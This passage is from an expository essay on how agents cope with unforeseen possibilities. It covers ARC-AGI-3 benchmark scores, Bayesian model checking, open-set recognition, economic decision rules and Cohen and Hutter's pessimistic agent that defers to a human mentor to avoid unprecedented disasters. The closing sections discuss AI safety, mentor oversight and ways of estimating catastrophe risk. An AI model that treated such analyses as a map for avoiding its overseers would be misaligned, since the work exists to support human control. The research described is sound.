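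The successes also attract more attention than the failures. The ecologist Mark Williamson proposed a rough rule that about one introduced species in ten becomes established and one in ten of those becomes a pest, though the rates vary widely. For every species that spreads as the zebra mussel did, many others die in the ballast tank or soon afterwards. Even groups that have survived for a long time can die out, as trilobites did after more than 200 million years. Lehman and colleagues accept that diversify-and-filter relies on the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. This is also an inference from past conditions to future ones, and it fails when the next catastrophe is of a kind the survivors have never faced.

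Developers can avoid the waste by discarding agents in simulation, but then someone has to invent the events that eliminate them, which again requires anticipating surprises. Lehman and colleagues suggest an approach that largely avoids this problem, in which competing language models train on text in the order people wrote it. Each period's new ideas would test models trained on earlier text, so nobody would have to invent the surprises.

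### The case for broad training

Large language models are an obvious difficulty for this critique. They learn mostly by predicting text from a fixed collection, which is a closed-world method, yet people use them for tasks that nobody listed beforehand. For example, a user can make up the rules of a card game and ask for a good move. Storing a separate solution for each of the many tasks in the training data would take far more capacity than learning procedures that work for many of them, and those procedures may also work for tasks outside the training data.

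Training on broad data also leaves fewer possibilities unforeseen. The maintenance agent's model didn't include a cracked casing, but people have written about cracked casings, leaks and false alarms, and a language model has probably trained on some of that writing. Broad data doesn't help with an invention that nobody has described yet.

Lehman and colleagues accept much of this. They call it an important discovery that a form of interpolation can produce so much useful language behaviour, and they expect the remaining weaknesses to appear on tasks that are poorly represented in the training data. Their examples include the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. These puzzles had stumped language models until shortly before Lehman and colleagues wrote. The puzzles' maker has since produced a harder version, which can be used to test their argument.

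### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and offers at most seven kinds of action. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do to them, and what completes a level. Later levels keep the same mechanics but add new objects and constraints (*VISTA*, 2026), so an agent has to keep revising what it learned at the start.

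The score compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h, taken from people playing the game for the first time. A completed level earns (h/a)², capped at 115%, and an unfinished one earns nothing. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 earns 25%. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the fifth carries 5/15. If an agent matched the baseline on the first level of four out of 55 such games and finished no other levels, it would score about 0.5% overall.

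That was roughly the best result when the benchmark appeared. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

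These results are from private games. The first and last two rows come from the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The others come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Newer work, such as *VISTA* from October, uses the public games. The Foundation doesn't accept public-game scores as a measure of progress because developers can prepare for those games.

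The harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best standard score. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore came from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

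Undisclosed rules may also explain less of the very low early scores than they seemed to. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. The same model had scored 0.4% on the original private games. The comparison is loose, because the private games are harder and the text versions lose some of the spatial logic. Still, it suggests that a model could discover rules of this kind once it no longer had to read them from a grid.

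*ARC-AGI-3* concludes instead that reading the grid was not the obstacle. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, although the grid was the same. But the harness let the model examine its past observations with code, which may have made the grid easier to read. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had built the harness around, so it helped with some new games but not others.

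### How much the scores count against the critique

Astra finished the games, and according to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it played a maze game by writing a program for navigation, then adding programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. This is similar to adding a new kind of thing to its model, which the maintenance agent could not do.

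These results count against the prediction that closed-world training leaves a model unable to handle tasks it has hardly seen. They do not refute the narrower claim that a Markov decision process cannot represent unforeseen possibilities, because a method can produce a better learner than its underlying mathematics requires, as evolution did.

A sceptic can answer that the games were not so unfamiliar. The Foundation released three sample games in July 2025, eight months before the full benchmark, so developers already knew the format and could have trained models on thousands of similar games, which would be another case of anticipate-and-train. The Foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it.

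Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, gives some support to this suspicion. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It identified the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this genre of game, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. A weak result on one unusual game is also thin evidence, and it concerns Opus 5, not Astra.

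The games are closed worlds even for an agent that has had no targeted training. Each is a Python program with fixed rules and a goal, so Solomonoff's universal prior includes them all. The designers also limited themselves to basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful movement, and rejected any game that fewer than two of ten human testers could finish. An agent that does well shows that it can quickly find the right hypothesis among a vast number, but not what it would do if no hypothesis it could form were right, if the task had no solution, or if the rules changed halfway through a level. ARC Prize likewise describes the mechanics and goals as "deterministic, closed-ended" and unlike the open-endedness of the real world.

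Failure also does little harm, because players can restart a level and some games have an undo button. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 was a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried them in search of a winning combination. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and an agent wastes one action on an object that turns out to be harmful, its score for that level falls from 100% to 91%. The same habit of trying unfamiliar things would kill the agent that found the mushroom, and the scoring would not have discouraged it.

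## Detecting a failed model and extending it

After 45 heads in 100 tosses, the coin agent favoured a 0.6 probability of heads over 0.2 by 82,000 to 1, although neither was right. Those odds only compare the two hypotheses. To find out whether either fits the data, the agent has to compare the tosses with what its model as a whole predicted.

### Predictive checks

If heads has a probability of 0.6, 100 tosses should give about 60 heads, and the chance of 45 or fewer is 0.0017. If heads has a probability of 0.2, the chance of 45 or more is about 1 in 70 million. Both hypotheses predict the data badly, and the agent is confident only because one is much worse than the other. The 18 heads in 30 tosses that led to similar odds would pass this check, because a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads gives 18 or fewer more than half the time.

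Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend a general version called a posterior predictive check. The analyst fits the model and then uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size as the real one:

p(y′ | y) = ∫ p(y′ | θ) × p(θ | y) dθ

Here y is the real data, y′ a simulated data set and θ the model's parameters. The analyst picks a statistic T that is large when the model fits badly, and calculates how often T(y′) is greater than T(y). If this rarely happens, the real data are unlike what the model normally produces.

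Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer to check a model with a graph rather than a single number, because a graph can also show how the model fails. In a study of American elections, Gelman and his co-authors first assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. They plotted survey responses against the fitted curves and saw that the model didn't fit. Without calculating the probability that either model was true, they let the effect of income vary by state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

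With enough data, almost any model fails a check. If a coin lands heads 59.8% of the time, a million tosses will usually be enough to reject a model with a 60% chance of heads, but an agent betting on heads at even odds would still gain 19.6% of its stake on average, instead of 20%. Gelman and Shalizi therefore look for errors that would undermine the particular conclusion they want to draw.

A posterior predictive check can also miss a serious error, because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. Suppose a mechanic has just replaced the pump's valve, and the cracked casing sets off four more alarms. Before those alarms, the maintenance agent's probability of wear was 0.01, and its model gave four alarms in a row a probability of

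0.01 × 0.9⁴ + 0.99 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0067.

That should be a warning. But if the agent first updates on the alarms, its probability of wear rises to 0.985, and the updated model gives another four alarms a probability of 0.65, so nothing seems wrong. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that statisticians dispute whether posterior predictive checks are too weak and whether it would be better to check predictions made before updating. An agent that keeps ordering valves should clearly check the earlier predictions. If two new valves in a row are each followed by four alarms, the model had given that a probability of about 1 in 22,500.

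### Open-set recognition

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It normally divides a total probability of 1 among the categories it has learned, so it has to put a new kind of object into one of them. In open-set recognition, a problem that Walter Scheirer and colleagues set out in 2013, the classifier may also answer "unknown".

An agent that answers "unknown" only when no category has a high probability can miss observations that fit none of its categories. Suppose edible and deadly mushrooms are equally common, with caps that average 6 cm and 10 cm wide respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Given a 15 cm cap, the agent would calculate that the mushroom is almost certainly deadly, even though the cap is five standard deviations wider than the deadly average and the mushroom probably belongs to neither kind.

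| Cap width | Odds that the mushroom is edible | Share of edible mushrooms at least this far from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 3,000 to 1 | 100% |
| 2 cm | 26 billion to 1 | 0.006% |

The classifier's confidence is far higher for the 2 cm mushroom, although that mushroom resembles neither kind. An open-set classifier needs a separate check on whether the input is typical of the assigned category.

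That check is harder for photographs than for cap widths. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on pictures of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. A check on cap width also can't detect a deadly new species whose caps are 6 cm wide.

### False alarms and missed novelty

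A stricter check catches more model failures but also raises more false alarms. For example, an agent that expects heads 60% of the time might stop betting if it sees too few heads in 30 tosses.

| The agent stops betting at | False alarms if the probability is 0.6 | Missed cases if the probability is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 heads or fewer | 0.8% | 77% |
| 13 heads or fewer | 4.8% | 50% |
| 15 heads or fewer | 18% | 23% |

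More data improves both figures. With 100 tosses and a limit of 52 heads, the agent makes each kind of error less than 7% of the time. But if unexpected coins are rare, most alarms will still be false. Suppose one coin in 100 lands heads 45% of the time and the rest behave as the agent expects. With 30 tosses and a limit of 13 heads, about nine alarms in ten will be false.

The agent can calculate the rate of false alarms from its own model, but not how much novelty it will miss, because that depends on what the novelty is like. For example, a coin that repeats three heads and two tails forever gives exactly 18 heads in every 30 tosses, so a check that counts heads will never detect the pattern.

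### Are these checks Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi call this kind of checking non-Bayesian because it can reject every hypothesis on a list without offering a replacement, whereas conditioning only compares the hypotheses with each other. They give the example of physicists around 1900, who knew from Mercury's orbit and other anomalies that something in Newtonian physics had to change but did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's approach falsificationist Bayesianism, since he builds models by Bayesian methods and then tries to refute them.

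The statistician Mark Schervish argued in 1995 that tests without an alternative have no place in Bayesian statistics. In his view, anyone willing to consider a model outside the list should add it to the list and calculate its probability. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every model that might be right, and that such a list would be unusable.

To apply Schervish's advice to the coin, suppose the agent gives a prior of 0.01 to the hypothesis that heads has some other probability, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This hypothesis makes all 101 possible totals of heads in 100 tosses equally likely, so it gives 45 heads a probability of 0.0099, compared with 0.0008 under 0.6. After those 100 tosses, the hypothesis has risen in probability from 0.01 to 0.19, and after 450 heads in 1,000 tosses it is practically certain. The enlarged model therefore leads to the same conclusion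 as the predictive check, but it needs more data to reject the original list. The check's figure of 0.0017 looks like much stronger evidence against the list than 0.19 does, but Gelman and Shalizi themselves warn that such figures can drastically overstate the evidence against a hypothesis.

When an agent can describe the alternatives to its model even vaguely, a check approximates a larger Bayesian model with less computation. A check can also reveal that the model is wrong when the agent can't describe any alternative, whereas conditioning only shifts probability among the hypotheses already listed. Checking still requires prior judgements. Someone has to guess which statistic would reveal a fault, and an agent deciding whether to act on a warning has to judge how common unlisted causes are.

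### An action that reveals other actions

An agent whose model has failed a check knows that something is missing from the model but doesn't know what. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) studied an agent that knows it may have overlooked some of its possible actions. They added an "explore" action to the usual Markov decision process. Exploring sometimes reveals a new action, which the agent can use from then on. It might mean pressing unfamiliar buttons in a video game or thinking about new ways to prove a theorem.

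Let D(t) be the chance that the agent's t-th attempt to discover a new action succeeds, given that one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. If the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite, the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this, even for an agent that knows how large a reward the missing action would bring.

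| D(t) | Chance of finding nothing in t attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.99ᵗ | 459 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1/(t + 1) | 99 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)) | No number is enough |

In the last row, the chance of failure never falls below 1/2. In some cases in between, the sum grows without limit, but so slowly that the agent needs exponentially many attempts.

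Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, which leads it to try every action. It stops exploring in a state once the sum of D reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With N = 10, a δ of 5% and a constant D of 1/100, it stops after 669 exploration attempts in each state.

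These results are theorems, and the paper has no experiments. The algorithm doesn't need to know how many actions exist, but it does need D, which means knowing how hard it is to think of something it hasn't thought of. The paper doesn't explain how exploring produces a new idea, and it assumes that exploring never changes the state, so exploring can't break the pump. Halpern and colleagues thought unforeseen states were less of a problem than unforeseen actions, since the agent can deal with a new state when it gets there. That holds only if the agent can recognise the new state, and the maintenance agent couldn't recognise a cracked casing.

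### Learning a variable from an expert

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives the agent an expert to ask. The expert watches and occasionally tells the agent that another action would have been better in the last step. The agent interprets this advice using only the variables it knows.

Suppose an expert tells the maintenance agent to stop the pump after one alarm and to keep running it after another, although the two situations look identical to the agent. If the expert is always right, the situations must differ in some way that the agent can't describe. The agent asks which variable differed between them, and the expert replies "the casing". The agent asks a similar question when situations that look identical bring different rewards.

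The agent then has to add the new variable to its model. It never recorded the casing's condition, so it can't use its old data to find out what the casing affects. In Innes and Lascarides's method, the agent discards the data but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as its new prior. It assigns a small probability, 10% in their experiments, to the new variable influencing a given old one. As in reverse Bayesianism, the relative probabilities of the old causal structures stay the same.

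Innes and Lascarides tested this on two standard problems: Coffee Robot, which has 256 combinations of state and action, and Factory, which has 774,144. In Coffee Robot, a robot fetches coffee for its owner and gets wet in the rain without an umbrella. At the start, the robot knew only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. In both problems, the agent learned to act almost optimally, and did so faster than a version that started again after every discovery. With a tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it already performed well enough for the expert to stay silent.

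An earlier paper, *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), measured the value of such discoveries. It used ten random decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards from 0 to 50. The agents learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence. The figures, averaged over 100 runs, show how much expected reward an agent's final policy lost compared with the best possible policy.

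| Agent | Problem where the learning agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Never extends its model | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Extends it but forgets its old conclusions | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Extends it and keeps them | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Extending the model removed most of the loss, though the agent remained well behind one that knew every variable from the start. The effect on total earnings was much smaller. On the problem in the middle column, the agent that extended its model earned less than 1% more over the whole run than the agent that never did, partly because each message from the expert replaced a chance to act.

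Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss falls to a level the expert tolerates, provided that every missing variable matters to the best policy somewhere. A companion paper, *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (2019), gives a similar guarantee for Bayesian decision networks. But both proofs assume an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. With a fallible expert, contradictory advice might be a mistake rather than a sign of a missing variable, and the agent would again have to balance false alarms against missed novelty. The agent also can't use this method to learn concepts that the expert lacks.

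### Hypotheses from language models

Language models can now do some of the expert's work by suggesting hypotheses or predicting their consequences. In *WorldLLM* (2025), a component called the Scientist writes hypotheses about an environment in ordinary language, and a language model called the Statistician uses them to predict what each action will do. An Experimenter, trained by reinforcement learning, then looks for results to which the Statistician assigned a low probability, and the Scientist revises the hypotheses. The predictive check is thus also used to gather data. An experimenter that looks for improbable results has to avoid wasting time on chance outcomes that better hypotheses can't make more predictable, such as the rolls of a fair die, where each face always has a probability of 1/6.

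The form of a hypothesis determines both what it can express and how easily an agent can test it. The agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) considers short programs that state the rules and goal of a game. It tests each program by replaying its own past actions in it, and then calculates

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(T) × P(E | T) × P(L | T)

where T is a program, E is the agent's experience and L is what other people have said about the game. A language model estimates how likely people would be to say those things if T were true. The agent can consider only rules that the programming language, VGDL, can express, such as what type of object each colour represents.

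*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) avoids that limit by having a language model write its predictions as sentences, based on its current understanding of the rules. Sentences can describe almost anything, but deciding whether one matches what happened takes judgement. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) studies agents that play the ARC-AGI-3 games and keep their hypothesis in a Python file, which they can run and test. It compares four versions of a coding agent. All four can use code, so the comparison tests the value of particular ways of modelling the game, not of code in general.

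Results so far have depended heavily on the model and the task. BoxingGym, a 2025 benchmark, tested language models on designing experiments and explaining the results. GPT-4o did badly, and giving it an explicit statistical model didn't reliably help. On ARC-AGI-3, a code harness greatly improved Claude Opus 4.6's score in one game but made no difference in another. The later GPT-6 Astra wrote and tested its own programs.

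A language model could suggest a cracked casing to the maintenance agent, and it might combine familiar ideas to propose something nobody has written about. But no known method guarantees that its suggestions will include the missing concept.

Another unsolved problem is how much to trust a hypothesis that someone wrote after seeing the data. Bayes' rule uses only a hypothesis's prior and likelihood, so it makes no adjustment for when the hypothesis was written. Suppose a language model looks at eight alarm readings and proposes that the pump was bound to produce exactly that record. The likelihood is 1, which is 256 times what it would be if all 2⁸ possible records were equally likely. But the language model could have written a matching hypothesis for any of the 256 records. If those hypotheses share the prior equally, each gets at most 1/256, which cancels the advantage. With a real proposal,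 nobody can list what else the language model might have written, so nobody knows how much to lower the prior.

The safest remedy is to write the hypothesis down and then collect new data. If the casing is cracked, four alarms will also follow the next new valve. The old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.0067, so seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of the crack by about 150, regardless of what prompted the hypothesis.

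### Dark speculation

An agent can't collect new data this way when the hypothesis concerns a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different method for estimating the risks of advanced AI. It divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. The method aims to help people imagine disasters in the last group before they happen.

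One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate its likelihood and cost, taking real events into account. The organisers combine these estimates into an overall figure for the risk, publish it with the story, and start again with a new story. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, and working on several kinds of risk in parallel. They argue that the process can expose neglected dangers and also calm exaggerated fears, because a frightening story may turn out to need a series of unlikely steps.

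*Dark Speculation* cites as a precedent an American programme for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. This shows that underwriters can price a disaster that has never happened. But the exercise mainly covered losses, and *Dark Speculation* also requires a probability, which is harder to estimate.

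A detailed story makes it easier to estimate losses but harder to judge probability. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, yet Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed version more likely. The underwriters need a probability for the whole class of disasters that the story represents, such as radioactive bombs in large cities. Someone has to define these classes so that no disaster falls into two of them.

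The expected loss depends heavily on the probabilities. Suppose past AI accidents have cost $10 million a year on average, and the writers imagine one that would cost $50 billion. If its probability is 1 in 1,000 each year, it adds $50 million to the expected annual loss, but at 1 in 10,000 it adds only $5 million. Experience would take a very long time to show which estimate is right, because the chance of a century without the accident is 90% on the higher estimate and 99% on the lower one.

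## Choosing actions and keeping goals with an incomplete model

It might take a century to find out whether underwriters were right about a rare accident, but governments and firms have to act long before then. An agent that knows its model is incomplete, and has no better one, is in the same position. Economists have described how people cope with fundamental uncertainty, and some have proposed rules for doing it well.

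### What people do when they can't calculate

Keynes lists three techniques that investors use when they have no basis for assigning a probability. They assume the present is a better guide to the future than past experience suggests. They treat current prices as a correct summary of future prospects until news arrives. And they copy the majority because they don't trust their own judgement.

Copying others works only if enough people judge for themselves. If 101 investors each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a share, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first, everyone agrees, but the majority is right only 60% of the time. A price based on copying can therefore change sharply once a few people lose confidence in it.

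People also hold money, although it earns nothing. Keynes calls the desire to hold it a "barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations". On his account, the interest rate is the premium people require to part with money. When distrust grows, the premium rises, because the supply of cash is limited and people can't all hold more of it. Davidson connects money with contracts, because a firm that holds cash can make its agreed payments even when unexpected bills arrive.

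Long contracts often leave terms open because the parties can't list everything that might happen. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. So even if neither landlord nor tenant thought that a pump casing might crack, their lease can determine who decides about repairs, though it doesn't ensure that this person will decide well.

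Kay and Mervyn King say that people plan around a reference narrative, a realistic story of how they expect things to go. A risk is anything that might derail the story. A good plan survives many such events, though nobody can show that it is optimal, even afterwards. Kay recommends building systems from parts that can fail separately and keeping more capacity than seems necessary. He says that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks treated spare capital as inefficient and returned it to their shareholders.

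Kay and King wrote in a book published in March 2020 that we should expect an epidemic from a virus that didn't yet exist. A hospital could prepare by keeping spare beds without knowing which virus would come, but it would still have to decide how many. If a spare ward costs 2 million a year and would prevent a loss of 100 million in an epidemic, it is worth having only if the yearly chance of an epidemic is above 2%. A narrative helps planners notice the danger, but they still need at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend.

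### Potential surprise

Shackle tried to do without probabilities. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he rejected both weighting outcomes by probability and adding up scores for all of a plan's possible outcomes. According to Earl and Littleboy's *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014), the book made him a star of the field for a time.

Shackle measured how surprised a person would be if something happened. On a scale from 0 to 10, 0 means that the person sees nothing to prevent it, and 10 means that the person thinks it impossible. For any two hypotheses A and B,

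surprise(A or B) = the smaller of surprise(A) and surprise(B).

In potential surprise theory, many incompatible outcomes can all have a surprise of 0, and adding another doesn't change the rest. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so giving some to a new hypothesis means lowering those of others. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, sees this difference as the theory's great advantage for risk analysis. Analysts who give a probability to everything they haven't thought of tend to make it too small. When new scenarios emerge, the analysts have to lower the probabilities of the old ones, and officials may then neglect an old scenario that is still dangerous.

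In the version Derbyshire sets out, a person judges how plausible each outcome of each plan is and imagines the gain or loss it would bring. For each plan, the person picks the gain and the loss that most attract attention, which Shackle called focus outcomes. The person then compares the plans using these pairs.

Suppose the city considering a tram line could buy buses instead. Shackle required only that attention increase with the size of a gain or loss and decrease with its surprise. For illustration, we can calculate attention by multiplying the size by (1 − surprise/10).

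| | Surprise | Tram line | Attention | Buses | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new transport device | 0 | +30 | 30 | +15 | 15 |
| A device that brings passengers | 6 | +100 | 40 | +25 | 10 |
| A device that takes them away | 4 | −100 | 60 | −20 | 12 |

The tram line's focus outcomes are the gain of 100, which scores 40, and the loss of 100, which scores 60. For the buses, the gain scores 15 and the loss scores 12. A city that weighs gains and losses equally will buy buses, since 15 − 12 is more than 40 − 60. If it cares twice as much about gains, it will build the tram line, since 80 − 60 is more than 30 − 12.

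The rule's main weakness is that it uses only the two focus outcomes. Suppose ten independent inventions could each empty the trams, and each has a surprise of 4. The tram line's focus loss is the same as if there were only one. But if each invention had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Shackle's measure can accommodate new hypotheses so easily because it doesn't depend on how many ways a plan can fail.

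Shackle's rule doesn't need a probability for possibilities the city hasn't thought of, but it still needs a gain or loss for them. Like maxmin, it therefore can't rank plans if that loss has no limit.

Derbyshire blames Britain's slow response to COVID-19 on expected-value thinking. The government relied on models that underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and he cites an estimate that a strict quarantine one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. But this mistake came from trusting a single estimate, not from using probabilities. Suppose cases are equally likely to double every three days or every five. After two weeks, they will have grown about 25-fold or 7-fold, an average of 16-fold. Someone who assumes a doubling time of four days will expect only 11-fold growth. A proper calculation of expected cases would have been an argument for acting sooner.

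### The value of flexibility

Another way to prepare for the unknown is to avoid choices that can't be undone. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance of learning more later is a reason to favour reversible actions. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck consider a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget now sells for $200, but next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $600 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

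Dixit and Pindyck's firm knows every possible price. David Kreps showed in 1979 how an agent might value flexibility without such a list. His agent chooses between menus, and will pick one item from its menu later. It considers a larger menu at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some items to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu makes that no better either. An agent that satisfies these conditions, and can compare any two menus, ranks them as if by

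V(M) = Σ max u(x, s)

where the sum runs over a set of states s, and the maximum is over the items x on the menu M.

For example, a mechanic might value a wrench alone at 5, a hammer alone at 3 and both together at 8. She chooses as though there were one state in which only the wrench is useful and another in which only the hammer is. Kreps derives these states from her choices, so she doesn't have to describe them. In a later paper he applied the idea to unforeseen contingencies. An agent may know from experience that surprises happen and keep spare tools without knowing what it will need them for. But it can only keep tools that already exist, and it can't use the formula to work out which of them would help with a fault nobody has imagined.

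*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) is about decisions that will branch in ways nobody can fully model. As the title suggests, the agent reasons about a shortened decision tree and relies on subjective evaluations. A simple two-period choice shows how much depends on those evaluations.

| | First period | Second period, no change | Second period, after the change |
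|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 8 | 10 | 6 |

If a change the agent can't name has probability p, committing has an expected total of 20 − 10p and waiting has 18 − 4p. Waiting is therefore better when p is above 1/3. The agent can choose between them without knowing the exact probability or what the change would be.

In the table, the fallback worth 6 always survives the change. If it instead survives with probability q and is otherwise worth nothing, waiting is better only when p × q is above 1/3. That requires p to be above 2/3 when q is 1/2, and it is impossible when q is 1/3 or less. An unforeseen change can destroy the fallback itself. Germans who kept their savings in cash for safety lost nearly everything in the inflation of 1923, and stopping the pump, the maintenance agent's safe option, might flood the building.

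The table also assumes that the change can only harm those who commit. If the change were equally likely to raise their second payment to 20 or cut it to 0, the expected total from committing would be 20 for any p, and waiting would never be worthwhile.

### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids doing what nobody has done before. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This is the maxmin rule applied to a set that changes as the agent learns.

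Suppose the agent gives one model a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A new plan has an expected reward of 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, while a familiar plan earns 0.5 under both. An ordinary Bayesian agent values the new plan at 0.82 and chooses it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers both models, so it chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.8, it considers only the first model and chooses the new plan.

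An agent this cautious might never learn anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

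The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a flood. Among the agent's models is one that matches the true world exactly until E happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. No evidence can count against this doomsday model relative to the truth while E hasn't happened. As long as the model is in the set that the agent considers, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose a different plan or let the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing E for the first time is at most

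(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior probability of the doomsday model.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even know what it is. The theorem comes as close as any to protecting against an unforeseen disaster, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's models. It also assumes that a program, within time and memory limits the designers choose, can tell from the agent's history and next action whether E is happening. If a cracked casing and a false alarm produce the same history, the agent can't treat stopping the pump as safe in one case and unprecedented in the other. To rule out a disaster completely, we also have to trust the mentor not to cause it.

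The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, the agent can ignore at most one part in 100 billion of its beliefs while keeping the probability of causing E below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent begins by assigning a high probability to the truth. If the doomsday model then has a probability of 0.0005, the agent can ignore one part in 200,000.

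Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of consulting the mentor approaches zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent will end up choosing heads more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes, and the calculations are intractable for any rich set of models.

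On the AI Alignment Forum, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) acknowledged that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts and is less likely to surpass its mentor. He wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be clearly safe. Rohin Shah commented that such an agent might end up always deferring. The theorem rules that out in the long run, but the long run may be longer than a pump owner's lifetime. The agent is also as reluctant to cause an unprecedented benefit as an unprecedented disaster, because the theorem applies to both.

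### Goals in a model that the agent must replace

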